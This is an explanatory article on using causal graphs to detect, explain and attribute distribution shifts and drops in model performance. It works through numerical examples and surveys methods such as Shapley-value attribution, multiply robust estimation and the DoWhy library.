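# Causal inference for diagnosing distribution shift in machine learning

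## What does a causal description of a distribution shift add?

A predictive machine-learning model learns a rule from examples that pair inputs, X, with an outcome, Y. The inputs might be a patient's vital signs and the outcome whether she developed sepsis, or the inputs might be a customer's recent activity and the outcome whether he cancelled his subscription. The examples come from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome in their setting. Learning theory's guarantees of good predictions on new cases apply only if those cases come from the same distribution, and in use they often do not. For example, a hospital may buy a model developed at another hospital, or a company may run a model for years while its customers change. The setting where a model was trained or validated is its source, and the setting where it is now used is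 its target. A distribution shift is a difference in P(X,Y) between the source and the target. Any setting with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a state or a month, is called an environment.

Most tools for handling shifts compare the two sets of data statistically. A causal description represents the processes that generate the data, so the analyst can look for the one that changed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented case. A sepsis model performs very well at the hospital that developed it and badly at another. Investigators find that the input distributions differ between the hospitals, so they try importance weighting, a standard remedy that gives source cases more or less weight to make the source data resemble the target data. Performance barely improves. Investigators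 later notice that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would produce different readings at each. The model needs recalibrated measurements, which reweighting the original patients cannot provide.

### The standard types of shift

The usual vocabulary comes from two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome among cases with given inputs, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of the inputs among cases with a given outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) always equals both P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y). Three types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

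- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. A model trained on younger patients meets older ones, but patients of any given age and condition face the same risk as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease is more common at the second hospital, but it produces the same symptoms there.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. A revised treatment protocol, for instance, gives patients with the same features a different prospect of recovery.

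Definitions of these types vary slightly. Butler and colleagues use "concept shift" only for a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) held fixed, and they add a fourth type in which P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) does not, as when new imaging equipment makes the same disease look different. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks the types by difficulty. According to that paper, reweighting and similar techniques can often partly address changes in P(X), P(Y) or P(X|Y), but when P(Y|X) changes, nothing learned in the source is guaranteed to still apply.

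That ranking is not reasonable, because a change in P(Y|X) can have several causes. The process that produces the outcome may have changed, an unrecorded common cause of X and Y may have become more frequent, or the data may now come from a differently selected group of people. All three appear as a change in P(Y|X), but they call for different responses. Butler and colleagues call the standard taxonomy "agnostic to causal structure" because it groups all inputs together, whether they cause the outcome, result from it, or only share a cause with it.

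### Mechanisms and interventions

To tell these situations apart, researchers draw a causal graph: a diagram without cycles, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the working definition. A is a direct cause of B if forcing A to take different values, with everything else held constant, changes the likelihood of B. One of the graphs in Butler and colleagues' paper concerns lung cancer. Smoking raises the risk of the disease, and the disease often brings weight loss, which gives the chain smoking → lung cancer → weight loss. (Their version also has age, occupational hazards and socio-economic status, which matter in practice but would clutter the illustration.)

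Each variable in such a graph has a mechanism, the process that produces it from its direct causes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write it as a function: the value of a variable depends on the values of its direct causes and on a random term of its own, independent of the random terms of the others. In terms of probabilities, the mechanism is P(variable | its causes), or simply the variable's own distribution if the graph shows no causes for it. The joint distribution is then the product of the mechanisms. For the lung cancer chain:

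P(smoking, cancer, weight loss) = P(smoking) · P(cancer | smoking) · P(weight loss | cancer)

The same joint distribution can also be factored in reverse, as P(weight loss) P(cancer | weight loss) P(smoking | cancer). Both products describe a single environment equally well, but they differ in how many factors change when the environment does. If fewer people smoke, only P(smoking) changes in the causal order, because smoking still affects cancer risk, and cancer still affects weight, as they did before. In the reverse order all three factors change. Weight loss becomes rarer, people who have lost weight are less likely to have cancer, and people with cancer are less likely to be smokers.

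The causal order has this advantage only if mechanisms can change independently of one another. For a single cause and effect, *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism carries no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Its example is gene splicing, where the basic cellular machinery may be much the same across species even though the genetic sequences it processes differ. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) draws the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from this assumption. Under this hypothesis, a new environment usually changes only a few mechanisms, and the rest can be reused.

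This is more plausible for cells than for institutions. A hospital that starts to receive sicker patients may well buy new equipment and rewrite its protocols in the same year, and Butler and colleagues argue that several components usually shift at once in healthcare. However, a causal description can show that some apparently compound shifts come from a change in a single mechanism. For example, P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) can all change because a common cause of X and Y becomes more frequent.

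A distribution shift is then an intervention, a change to one mechanism that leaves the others as they were. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that nobody has to intend the change, since tastes drift and training data often fail to match the conditions of use. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard interventions, which set a variable's value and cut it off from its usual causes, from soft ones, which alter how it responds to those causes. When a patient builds up resistance to a drug, the intervention is soft because the same dose still acts on the illness, but less strongly. Most real shifts are soft. A few change the graph itself. For example, if a new tax begins to affect demand that previously depended on price alone, the tax has to be added to the direct causes of demand.

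A causal description narrows down what could have changed between source and target. With ten variables, there are 5,120 distributions of one variable given some subset of the others (10 × 2⁹), and any of them might differ; the graph reduces them to ten mechanisms. It also shows the analyst what a given change should leave unaffected. Suppose, to borrow again from Butler and colleagues, that a health service widens its screening for lung cancer and so catches the disease earlier. Patients are then less ill at diagnosis and have lost less weight, so P(weight loss | cancer) changes. This makes a model that relies on weight loss less reliable, but on this graph it doesn't affect a model that predicts the disease from smoking history, because no arrow leads from weight loss back to the disease.

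### Predicting from causes and from effects

Of the two lung cancer models, the one that estimates the risk of cancer from smoking history makes a causal prediction, meaning that it predicts an effect from its cause. The one that estimates the probability of cancer from weight loss makes an anticausal prediction, meaning that it predicts a cause from its effect. Much of medical diagnosis is anticausal, since doctors infer diseases from symptoms.

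Causal direction matters because it determines whether P(Y|X), the quantity a predictive model estimates, is a mechanism. It is one in causal prediction when the inputs include all the direct causes of Y. If the distribution of inputs then changes, the independence assumption gives no reason to expect P(Y|X) to change too, so we would naturally expect covariate shift. The model may still need adjusting. Schölkopf and colleagues caution in the 2012 paper that learning from limited data tends to produce a simple function that fits well where source cases are plentiful but may fit poorly where the target cases lie.

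In anticausal prediction the mechanism is P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) is a mixture of two ingredients that Bayes' rule puts together:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

When P(Y) changes, the left-hand side changes too. Suppose that, everywhere, weight loss occurs in 60% of people with lung cancer and 5% of people without it. In a clinic where 2% of patients have lung cancer, about 20% of those who have lost weight have it. In a clinic where 10% of patients have lung cancer, about 57% of those who have lost weight do. The correct prediction for the same patient is nearly three times as high in the second clinic, even though the rates of weight loss among people with and without cancer are the same in both.

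The causal direction can take some care to establish when the input is an image. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the annotation could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A doctor who outlines a tumour on a scan would have drawn a different outline on a different scan, so predicting the outline is causal. Predicting biopsy-confirmed melanoma from a photograph of the skin lesion is anticausal, because the laboratory examines the biopsy and not the photograph. If the same photograph were instead labelled "suspicious" after a visual examination, the task would be causal. The test doesn't settle every case. A radiologist's report reads like a description of the scan, but the radiologist may also have seen the patient's blood results.

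### The same loss from two different causes

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the diagnosis depends entirely on whether X causes Y or Y causes X. A fixed model predicts Y as 0.5X, and its users measure the average squared error. In case 1, Y is normally distributed with mean m and variance 1, and X equals Y plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Y could be the severity of an infection and X a blood marker that rises with it. In case 2, X is normally distributed with mean m and variance 1, and Y equals X plus the same kind of noise. X could be an exposure and Y the damage it does. In both cases, m is 0 in the source distribution and 1 in the target.

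In case 1, the prediction error is Y − 0.5X = 0.5Y − 0.5 · noise, and its mean square is 0.25(m² + 1) + 0.25. In case 2, the error is 0.5X + noise, with a mean square of 0.25(m² + 1) + 1. The mean squared error therefore grows by 0.25 in both cases when m goes from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues give the general formula for this increase, which is (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases for a model φX and a mean that moves from μ₁ to μ₂.

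| | Case 1: Y causes X | Case 2: X causes Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism that changed | P(Y) | P(X) |
| Mechanism that stayed the same | P(X given Y) | P(Y given X) |
| Mean of X | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Mean of Y | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Squared error of the model 0.5X | 0.50 → 0.75 | 1.25 → 1.50 |
| Best guess of Y given X | 0.5X → 0.5X + 0.5 | X → X |

A dashboard that tracked average inputs, average outcomes and the loss of accuracy would show the same changes in both columns. The columns differ in the last row. In case 1, half of the variance of X comes from Y and half from noise, so the best guess of Y is its mean plus half of X's deviation from its own mean, which is m + 0.5(X − m), or 0.5X + 0.5m. When m goes from 0 to 1, this guess rises by 0.5 at every value of X. Anyone who tested for a change in P(Y|X) would find one and report concept shift. The report would be correct, but it could easily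 be misread as a change in how the infection raises the marker, when infections have simply become more severe. By the definitions above, the same event is also a label shift.

Importance weighting on the inputs doesn't help in case 1. The source data support the guess 0.5X at every value of X, so reweighting them returns the same rule, and the error stays at 0.75. Adding 0.5 to each prediction brings the error back to 0.50. The team could calculate this correction without seeing any outcomes from the target. If X is still Y plus noise that averages zero, and the mean of X has risen by 1, then the mean of Y has also risen by 1, while the average prediction has risen by only 0.5. So one number is enough to correct the type of shift that *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* ranks as the hardest, provided that the team knows the direction of causation between X and Y.

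In Case 2, by contrast, the model was already poor before the shift. The best rule there is X itself, which has an error of 1.00 before and after the shift, and the source data were enough to find it. Adding 0.5 to the predictions would also cancel the extra loss here, but the error would still be 1.25 and the slope would still be wrong.

### Detecting, explaining and correcting

The example involves three separate tasks that people often treat as one. Detecting a shift means showing that the source and target distributions differ. Explaining it means finding which mechanism changed, and perhaps by how much. Correcting for it means changing the model, the data or the equipment so that predictions are good again.

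*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) observes that teams running production systems can detect from monitoring that something changed, but not why, so engineers trace the cause by hand. Its running example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded customer activity may shift because the company now has more young users, whose habits have not changed. In that case, P(demographics) has changed and P(activity | demographics) has not. If activity shifts while demographics are stable, engineers should suspect the mechanism that produces the activity figures, where a data-processing job might have failed. Retraining the model could be right for the influx of young users. If a job failed, the engineers should repair it instead, because a retrained model would learn from corrupted figures.

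Detection also says little about harm. Zhang and colleagues stress that many shifts have no effect on a particular model and that some improve its performance, which is why they go on from explanation to attribution, the division of a total change into parts assigned to individual mechanisms. (They use Shapley values for this, a rule from game theory that averages a contributor's added effect over every order in which the contributors can enter.)

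A sound explanation also doesn't guarantee a correction. Castro and colleagues discuss health centres that label the same image differently because their annotation policies differ. The cause is known, but without further assumptions about how the policies differ, they see no clear solution other than recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the images again. Conversely, a team with plenty of recent outcomes from the target distribution can sometimes correct a model by retraining it, without learning what caused the shift. This is often not an option in medicine, where outcomes take time to arrive and, as Butler and colleagues note, privacy rules and computing costs can rule out retraining.

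### The price in assumptions

A causal description requires assumptions that may be impossible to confirm from the data. For their method, Zhang and colleagues assume that the causal graph is known, every variable in the system is observed, and the shifts are independent changes to one or more mechanisms.

No amount of source data from case 1 could determine the causal graph. X and Y have exactly the joint distribution they would have if X came first, with variance 2, and Y were 0.5X plus noise of variance 0.5. The 2012 paper by Schölkopf and colleagues explains that a method can infer the direction under some departures from this pattern, but not when the relation is linear and the noise is normally distributed. The target data help up to a point. If X came first, the shift in case 1 would require two changes, a higher mean for X and an extra 0.5 in the rule that produces Y, whereas a single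 change is enough if Y came first. An analyst who believes that mechanisms rarely change together will prefer the single change. But that belief is one of the assumptions in question, and it would be false for a hospital that changed its patients and its laboratory in the same month.

If a hidden confounder affects both the inputs and the outcome, Barboza and colleagues note, observational data alone cannot establish that the causal effect of the inputs has stayed the same. Even when the analyst has located the right variable, the data may not show which intervention changed it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that, after tampering, lands heads three times in four. Turning half of the tails into heads would produce this result, but so would turning every tail into a head and half of the heads into tails.

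Butler and colleagues, who advocate the causal approach, concede that graphs of real systems are often misspecified or incomplete, and that some sources of shift, such as professional norms or how a hospital allocates its resources, may be impossible to describe formally. They still think a rough graph is worth having, because even the direction of a single arrow can change the choice of remedy, as it does in the two cases above. But a wrong arrow is not obvious from the results. When Zhang and colleagues ran their method on synthetic data in which X caused Y, but gave it the reversed graph, it attributed the loss partly to P(Y) and partly to P(X|Y), neither of which was a mechanism in the process that generated the data. The shares add up to the full loss whichever way the analyst draws the arrow, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error.

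## How is a change in the data traced to its source?

An analyst who has a causal graph can trace a shift by working out what the data would look like if only some of the mechanisms had changed. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, turn this idea into a method with four steps:

1. Factor the joint distribution into one mechanism per variable, following the graph.
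2. Estimate every mechanism twice, once from the source data and once from the target data.
3. Start with all the source mechanisms and replace them with their target versions one at a time.
4. After each replacement, calculate the distribution that the mixed set of mechanisms would produce, and record how far the quantity of interest has moved.

The mixed distributions are hypothetical. Suppose one winter is colder than the last, and many households insulated their homes in between. Nobody has data on the colder winter without the insulation. But the source data show how much gas an uninsulated home burns at each temperature, and the target data show how often each temperature occurred, so the analyst can combine the two. This assumes that one mechanism can change without altering the others. Budhathoki and colleagues also assume that the graph is the same in the source and the target.

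Let X be how much colder than usual a day is, and Y how much more gas than usual a household burns, both in convenient units. In the source, X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y equals X plus noise. In the target, X has mean 1 and the same variance, and Y equals 0.5X plus noise, because insulation halves the effect of the cold. In both, the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

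### Dividing the change in the joint distribution

Budhathoki and colleagues measure how far the joint distribution has moved with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a target distribution P̃ and a source distribution P, it is

D(P̃ ‖ P) = Σ P̃(x) · log(P̃(x) / P(x))

The sum runs over every possible case x and becomes an integral when the variables are continuous. The ratio is the probability of a case in the target divided by its probability in the source. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the target cases. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

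Each joint distribution is a product of mechanisms, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per mechanism. The divergence therefore splits in the same way:

D(P̃ ‖ P) = Σⱼ D(P̃(Xⱼ | its causes) ‖ P(Xⱼ | its causes))

A mechanism that has not changed contributes zero, and no contribution can be negative.

For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means that differ by d, the divergence is d²/2. The mean of the temperature variable moved by 1, so the weather contributes 0.5. The source mechanism predicts gas use of X and the target mechanism predicts 0.5X, a difference of 0.5X, so the divergence on a day with a given X is X²/8. In the target, the average of X² is 2 (a variance of 1 plus a squared mean of 1), so the change in P(Y|X) contributes 0.25. The total is 0.75.

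The second contribution depends on which days the analyst averages over. The formula uses the days of the target winter. On the milder days of the source, the average of X² is 1, and the same insulation would contribute only 0.125. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that this need for a reference distribution slightly spoils the additive split, and consider it hard or impossible to avoid. The divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. It is 0.75 from target to source, as above, but would be 0.625 from source to target. For changes over time, the researchers prefer to ask how probable the new data are under the old model, not the reverse.

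### Explaining a change in one variable

People usually want to know why one variable changed. A gas supplier, for instance, would ask why average use rose from 0 to 0.5. Splitting the joint divergence can't explain such a change, because getting the distribution of Y alone requires summing over all values of X, which mixes the two mechanisms. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore return to replacing the mechanisms one at a time, where the result depends on the order of replacement.

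If the weather turns colder first, average use in the uninsulated homes rises from 0 to 1, and insulation then lowers it to 0.5. If the insulation comes first, average use stays at 0 because the days are no colder than normal on average, and the colder weather then raises it to 0.5.

| Order of replacement | Mean of Y at each stage | Added by P(X) | Added by P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X) first | 0 → 1 → 0.5 | +1.00 | −0.50 |
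| P(Y given X) first | 0 → 0 → 0.5 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | | +0.75 | −0.25 |

The last row is the answer that Budhathoki and colleagues give. To avoid an arbitrary choice of order, they use the Shapley value, with the mechanisms as the contributors. With n mechanisms, the share of mechanism j is

φⱼ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders of [v(mechanisms before j, and j) − v(mechanisms before j)]

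where v is the change in the quantity of interest once the listed mechanisms have taken their target form. Ten mechanisms have 3,628,800 possible orders, but the analyst only needs v for the 1,024 possible combinations. That is still a lot of estimation, and the number doubles with every further variable, so large systems need approximations.

The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total change. Two mechanisms that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal shares. A mechanism that never adds anything gets zero. If the quantity of interest is the sum of two others, each mechanism's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

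The answers for the same shift differ considerably depending on what the analyst wants to explain. In the gas example, the shares for four possible questions are as follows.

| Quantity to explain | Share of P(X) | Share of P(Y given X) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence of the joint distribution | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Mean of Y | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Variance of Y | 0.00 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
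| Divergence of the distribution of Y | 0.156 | −0.046 | 0.110 |

(The first row is the additive split, and the others are Shapley values.)

The joint divergence measures how badly the source model describes the target data. Both changes make that description worse, so both contributions are positive. One change can raise the mean of Y while the other lowers it, so a mechanism can have a negative share of the change in the mean. The variance of Y fell from 2 to 1.25 entirely because of the insulation, since temperatures vary as much as before around their new average. In the last row, the insulation has a negative share because it brings the distribution of gas use closer to what it was before the cold winter. An analyst who reports that a mechanism "accounts for most of the shift" therefore has to say which quantity the shares refer to.

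### From formulas to data

With real data, the analyst has to estimate the mechanisms, and two estimates of the same mechanism will almost always differ slightly. Variables whose mechanisms have not changed will then get small non-zero shares. To limit this, Budhathoki and colleagues first test each mechanism for a change. They stack the source and target data, label every row with the dataset it came from, and test whether a variable is independent of the label given its direct causes. If the test finds no dependence, they can set the variable's contribution to zero and estimate its mechanism from both datasets together, which also makes the estimate more precise. The test doesn't assume a particular form for the relation between variables. It may miss a real change when data are scarce, and the changed mechanism then gets a share of zero.

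Budhathoki and colleagues simulated data in which the final variable was the sum of one to four independent inputs plus noise, and shifted the means of a random selection of these variables. They then estimated the mechanisms with either linear regression, which has the correct form for these data, or gradient-boosted trees, which assume much less about the form. With 500 observations and shifts of between 1 and 5 in each affected variable, the errors in the shares from linear regression added up to 0.29 on average (standard error 0.21). The trees improved with more data but remained less accurate than linear regression, and their errors grew with the size of the shift. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of finding the right model in a wider class. Another likely reason is that a large shift moves the inputs to values that are rare in the source data, where trees extrapolate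 poorly.

These simulations test the estimates but not the averaging over orders. The variables add up and only their means change, so each mechanism contributes the same amount in every order.

The paper's real-world case compares the incomes of men and women in 30,718 records from the 1994 US census. The two groups serve as source and target, and the outcome is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Budhathoki and colleagues used an algorithm to find which of education, occupation and income were directly connected, then chose the directions of the arrows from domain knowledge. In the resulting graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. The difference in mean income came mostly from P(occupation | education), while P(education) and P(income | education, occupation) contributed close to zero. This means the gap arose mostly because men and women with the same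 level of education worked in different occupations.

### Combining regression and weighting

The method depends on good estimates of hypothetical quantities, such as average gas use in the cold winter without insulation, which is correctly 1 in the example. An analyst can estimate this quantity in two standard ways. The first is to use regression to learn how gas use depends on temperature in the source data, then average the regression's predictions over the target winter's temperatures. The second is importance weighting, which averages the gas use recorded in the source data with more weight on cold days. Either approach fails if the regression or weights it uses are wrong.

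Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, combine the two:

estimate = target average of g(X) + source average of a(X) · (Y − g(X))

Here g is the regression and a(X) is the weight on a source case. The first term is the usual regression estimate. The second term reweights the regression's errors on the source data, where Y is known, to estimate its average error in the target.

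In the gas example, suppose the regression predicts 0.8X when the correct rule is X. The target's mean temperature is 1, so the first term is 0.8. The regression's errors average 0.2X at temperature X, so with correct weights the second term is 0.2, and the estimate is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, the correct value. Now suppose the regression is right but the weights are wrong and count every source day equally. The regression's errors average zero at every temperature, so the second term is zero whatever the weights, and the estimate is again 1. If the regression predicts 0.8X and the weights are also equal, the second term is the source average of 0.2X, which is zero, and the estimate stays at 0.8.

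This property is called double robustness. For a longer chain of variables, Quintas-Martinez and colleagues fit one regression and one set of weights for each explanatory variable. Their estimate is multiply robust, meaning that it is correct if, for every variable, the regression or the weights are right. Flexible machine-learning models usually get neither exactly right, but the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it can shrink quickly as data accumulate even if each error shrinks slowly. The researchers can therefore attach valid standard errors and confidence intervals to the shares in large samples.

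The estimator still requires the datasets to overlap. If the target winter had days colder than any in the source, the regression would have to extrapolate, and there would be no source days that cold to give more weight to.

In simulations with three variables and 1,000 observations per dataset, the combined estimator performed about as well as regression alone when both models had the correct form. Its average error in the share attributed to the middle variable's mechanism was 0.037, compared with 0.036 for regression and 0.043 for weighting. When the researchers left necessary terms out of either the regression or the weights, the combined estimator did as well as whichever method was still correct, while the other method had much larger errors. When they left terms out of both, it was only about as good as the better of the two, and clearly worse than with correct models. With neural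 networks and boosted trees, its error was generally no higher than that of the better single method. It also did significantly better in chains of 10 to 100 variables.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues then returned to the income question with the same graph, but with hourly wages from a 2015 US survey of 18,137 employed men and 14,382 employed women. Women earned $7.91 an hour less in the full sample. The estimated shares, which add up to a gap of $7.76, were:

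| Mechanism | Share of women's wages minus men's |
|---|---|
| P(education) | +$1.13 |
| P(occupation given education) | −$2.08 |
| P(wage given occupation and education) | −$6.81 |

Women's education slightly narrowed the gap, and most of the gap lay between men and women with the same education and occupation. The 1994 study put the share from such differences close to zero. The two results may be compatible, since they concern different years and outcomes, and a yes-or-no measure of earning over $50,000 hides pay differences among people on the same side of that threshold. But read alone, the first study might lead someone to focus on access to occupations, and the second on pay within them. The second study also does not establish why pay differs. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues describe the largest share as residual variation, which could reflect work experience, discrimination in promotion,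 or differences in wage bargaining.

### Software and recent uses

Both methods are available in DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal inference. Its `gcm.distribution_change` function takes a graph, an old dataset, a new dataset and the variable to explain. It fits the mechanisms to each dataset, draws samples from the mixed models and returns a score for each variable. The user can choose the measure of change, such as a divergence or a difference in variances.

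The documentation page *Attributing Distributional Changes* gives an example with four software services. Service Z needs results from X and Y, and W needs the result from Z. Before an update, Z waits for X and Y at the same time, so its delay depends on the slower of the two. The update accidentally makes Z wait for one and then the other, so their delays add up. Delays rise at both Z and W, and an engineer who looked at each service separately could suspect either. When the engineer uses the function to explain the change at W, it gives Z a score of 0.740, W 0.013, Y 0.001 and X −0.007.

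The method has been harder to apply to real systems. In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the original method, applied it to two years of daily data from a global e-commerce site to explain changes in individual vendors' revenue. The data varied so much that month-to-month comparisons gave no statistically significant results, so they compared whole years. In simulations where the graph was correct, the method identified the right causes with 100 observations per period but not with 30, which is about a month of daily records. It was also slow. With 34 variables and a year of daily data, an estimate took minutes, and confidence intervals could take more than ten minutes.

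The system that Zhou and colleagues deployed is simpler. It breaks revenue down with business formulas, such as units sold times average price, and adds a few causal links where the evidence for them is strong, for instance from price to units sold. It covers more than 130 metrics and took 1.6 seconds in their example. It can't handle metrics without such a formula, though they say over 95% of metrics have one.

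In *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions*, Song, Mueller and Manatakis (2026) used mechanism attribution as one stage of a search for genes that could move cells from one state to another. They tested it on melanoma cells in which other researchers had disabled a single gene. The source data came from 5,039 unaltered cells and the target data from 132 to 170 altered cells, with measurements of 36 genes. In all three cases, the disabled gene had the highest attribution score. For the gene B2M the score was 1.58, and the next highest was 0.062. These are favourable cases, because disabling a gene drastically changes a single mechanism. On synthetic data with 100 variables, ten of them altered, the full procedure recovered 95% of the altered variables, compared with 24% for a simple ranking by how much each variable had shifted. The difference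 isn't due to the attribution scores alone, because the procedure ranks variables first by how consistently a later optimisation stage selects them.

*Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) connects the additive split of the divergence to explaining a single unusual incident. It treats the incident as a shift from the usual distribution to one in which a given set of events is certain. Each event's share of the explanation then depends on how improbable it was given its causes. Suppose a power cut has a probability of 1 in 100, and a backup generator fails in 1 power cut out of 10. The combination has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The power cut accounts for log 100 / log 1,000, or two thirds, of the explanation, and the generator failure for one third.

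Leest and colleagues propose applying attribution in stages to machine-learning systems in production. Engineers would first find the subsystem where the shift arose, which would identify the team responsible. They would then look for the faulty component within that subsystem and, if they found no internal fault, turn to outside causes such as a change in customer behaviour. The researchers illustrate this research plan with scenarios but have not tested it on a working system.

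### Is the average over orders a causal fact?

Some of the numbers in the gas example are causal claims, whose truth does not depend on the order the analyst chooses. Colder weather alone would have raised average use by 1, insulation alone would have left it unchanged, and the two together raised it by 0.5. The separate effects add up to 1, so combining the changes contributes a further −0.5, because insulation saves extra gas only when there is extra cold. Any division of the total between the two mechanisms has to allocate this −0.5. The Shapley value gives half of it to each mechanism, while each single order gives all of it to the mechanism that changes last.

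Zhou and colleagues argue that the causal graph can determine the order in which variables are changed. If price affects units sold, they say, an average over all orders includes some that are causally impossible. They define a variable's true contribution as what it adds after its causes have changed. In the gas example, this definition assigns +1 to the weather and −0.5 to the insulation.

This argument is not convincing as a general rule. The graph gives the order in which values arise on a particular day, when the temperature affects how much gas a household burns, but not the order in which the mechanisms changed. A household can insulate its home before a cold winter as easily as after one. In simulations where both price and units sold change, Zhou and colleagues find that their method comes closest to the true contributions, but they define these contributions by the same ordering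 that the method uses. They also accept that when the causes are independent of one another, there is no unique causal order and hence no true split to recover.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues support both approaches and say the choice depends on the application. They point out that following the causal order takes much less computation, because it needs only one mixed distribution per explanatory variable, while exact Shapley values need every combination. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse*, a digital-health paper, uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among eleven barriers. It is more explicit about what the shares mean, treating them as an allocation that depends on its model and "not as a causal claim".

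In general, Shapley shares are better read as a convention for dividing up what the mechanisms do jointly. The mixed distributions are causal if the graph is right, but the averaging is a convention. It serves the purpose Budhathoki and colleagues had in mind, directing attention to a few variables in a large system where something is always changing, but it is less useful for deciding what to do next. If households lost their insulation while the weather stayed cold, the gas supplier would see average use rise by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. A prediction based on the insulation's Shapley share of −0.25 would be a rise of only 0.25.

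## How is a drop in model performance divided among its causes?

Suppose the gas supplier forecasts each household's use from the temperature. It fitted its model, f(X) = X, in the source winter, when that rule was correct. The model's loss, measured as the average squared error, was 1.00, all of it noise. In the target winter the homes have insulation, so the error on a given day is −0.5X plus noise. The days are also colder, so the average of X² is now 2 and the loss is 0.25 · 2 + 1 = 1.50.

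The change in weather accounted for two thirds of the divergence between the two winters, but on its own it would have left the loss at 1.00, because the rule f(X) = X is correct at every temperature in uninsulated homes.

A tiny shift can also increase the loss a lot. Suppose 1% of homes have a heated pool, which the model ignores, and burn 10 units more than it predicts. Each adds 100 to the squared error. If the share of homes with pools rises to 2%, the loss goes up by 1.00, twice the increase from the weather and the insulation together. The divergence from this change is only 0.004, compared with 0.5 for the weather.

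Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, explain that a large shift may be harmless because the model makes little use of the variable or because the performance measure is insensitive to that kind of shift. They studied a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on the general patients it was trained for and 53% on patients with heart failure. Using a standard comparison of averages, they found a significant shift in nearly all 20 inputs. When they analysed performance instead, two diagnosis codes, both related to drugs or substance use, had the highest estimated contributions among the diagnoses, and most of the others contributed little or nothing.

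### From a change in the data to a change in the loss

Zhang and colleagues take the mixed distributions and the Shapley value from Budhathoki and colleagues and apply them to the loss. The value of a set C of mechanisms becomes

v(C) = average loss when only the mechanisms in C have their target form − average loss in the source

The model stays fixed throughout. The graph can include variables that the model doesn't use, because a change in one of them may still alter the inputs or the outcome.

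In the gas example there are two mechanisms and two orders of replacement:

| Order of replacement | Loss at each stage | Added by P(X) | Added by P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X) first | 1.00 → 1.00 → 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| P(Y given X) first | 1.00 → 1.25 → 1.50 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | | +0.125 | +0.375 |

The insulation's share of the extra loss is three quarters, although it contributed only a third of the divergence. The weather also has a share because the model's errors on insulated homes grow as the temperature moves away from normal. As before, a cause's share can differ from the amount the loss would fall if that cause were reversed. If temperatures returned to normal and the insulation stayed, the loss would fall by 0.25, which is twice the weather's share.

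Zhang and colleagues derive the shares for any linear model φX. The mean of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂ with a constant variance σ², and the slope of the true relation moves from θ₁ to θ₂:

share of P(X) = ½(μ₂² − μ₁²) · [(θ₂ − φ)² + (θ₁ − φ)²]

share of P(Y|X) = [σ² + ½(μ₁² + μ₂²)] · [(θ₂ − φ)² − (θ₁ − φ)²]

Both formulas contain φ, so the answer depends on the model. The divergence does not, so it is the same in every row of this table:

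| Model | Loss, source → target | Share of P(X) | Share of P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 → 1.50 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| 0.71X | 1.09 → 1.09 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.5X | 1.25 → 1.00 | +0.125 | −0.375 |

The insulation improves the third model because it makes 0.5X the correct rule. For the second model, the two effects cancel, so a team that monitored only the loss would see no change.

A nearly steady average can also hide harm to one group of people. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% accurate at another. This small difference could come from a large drop among a small group of patients. Dividing the average drop among its causes would reveal little about this, so they test directly for badly affected subgroups.

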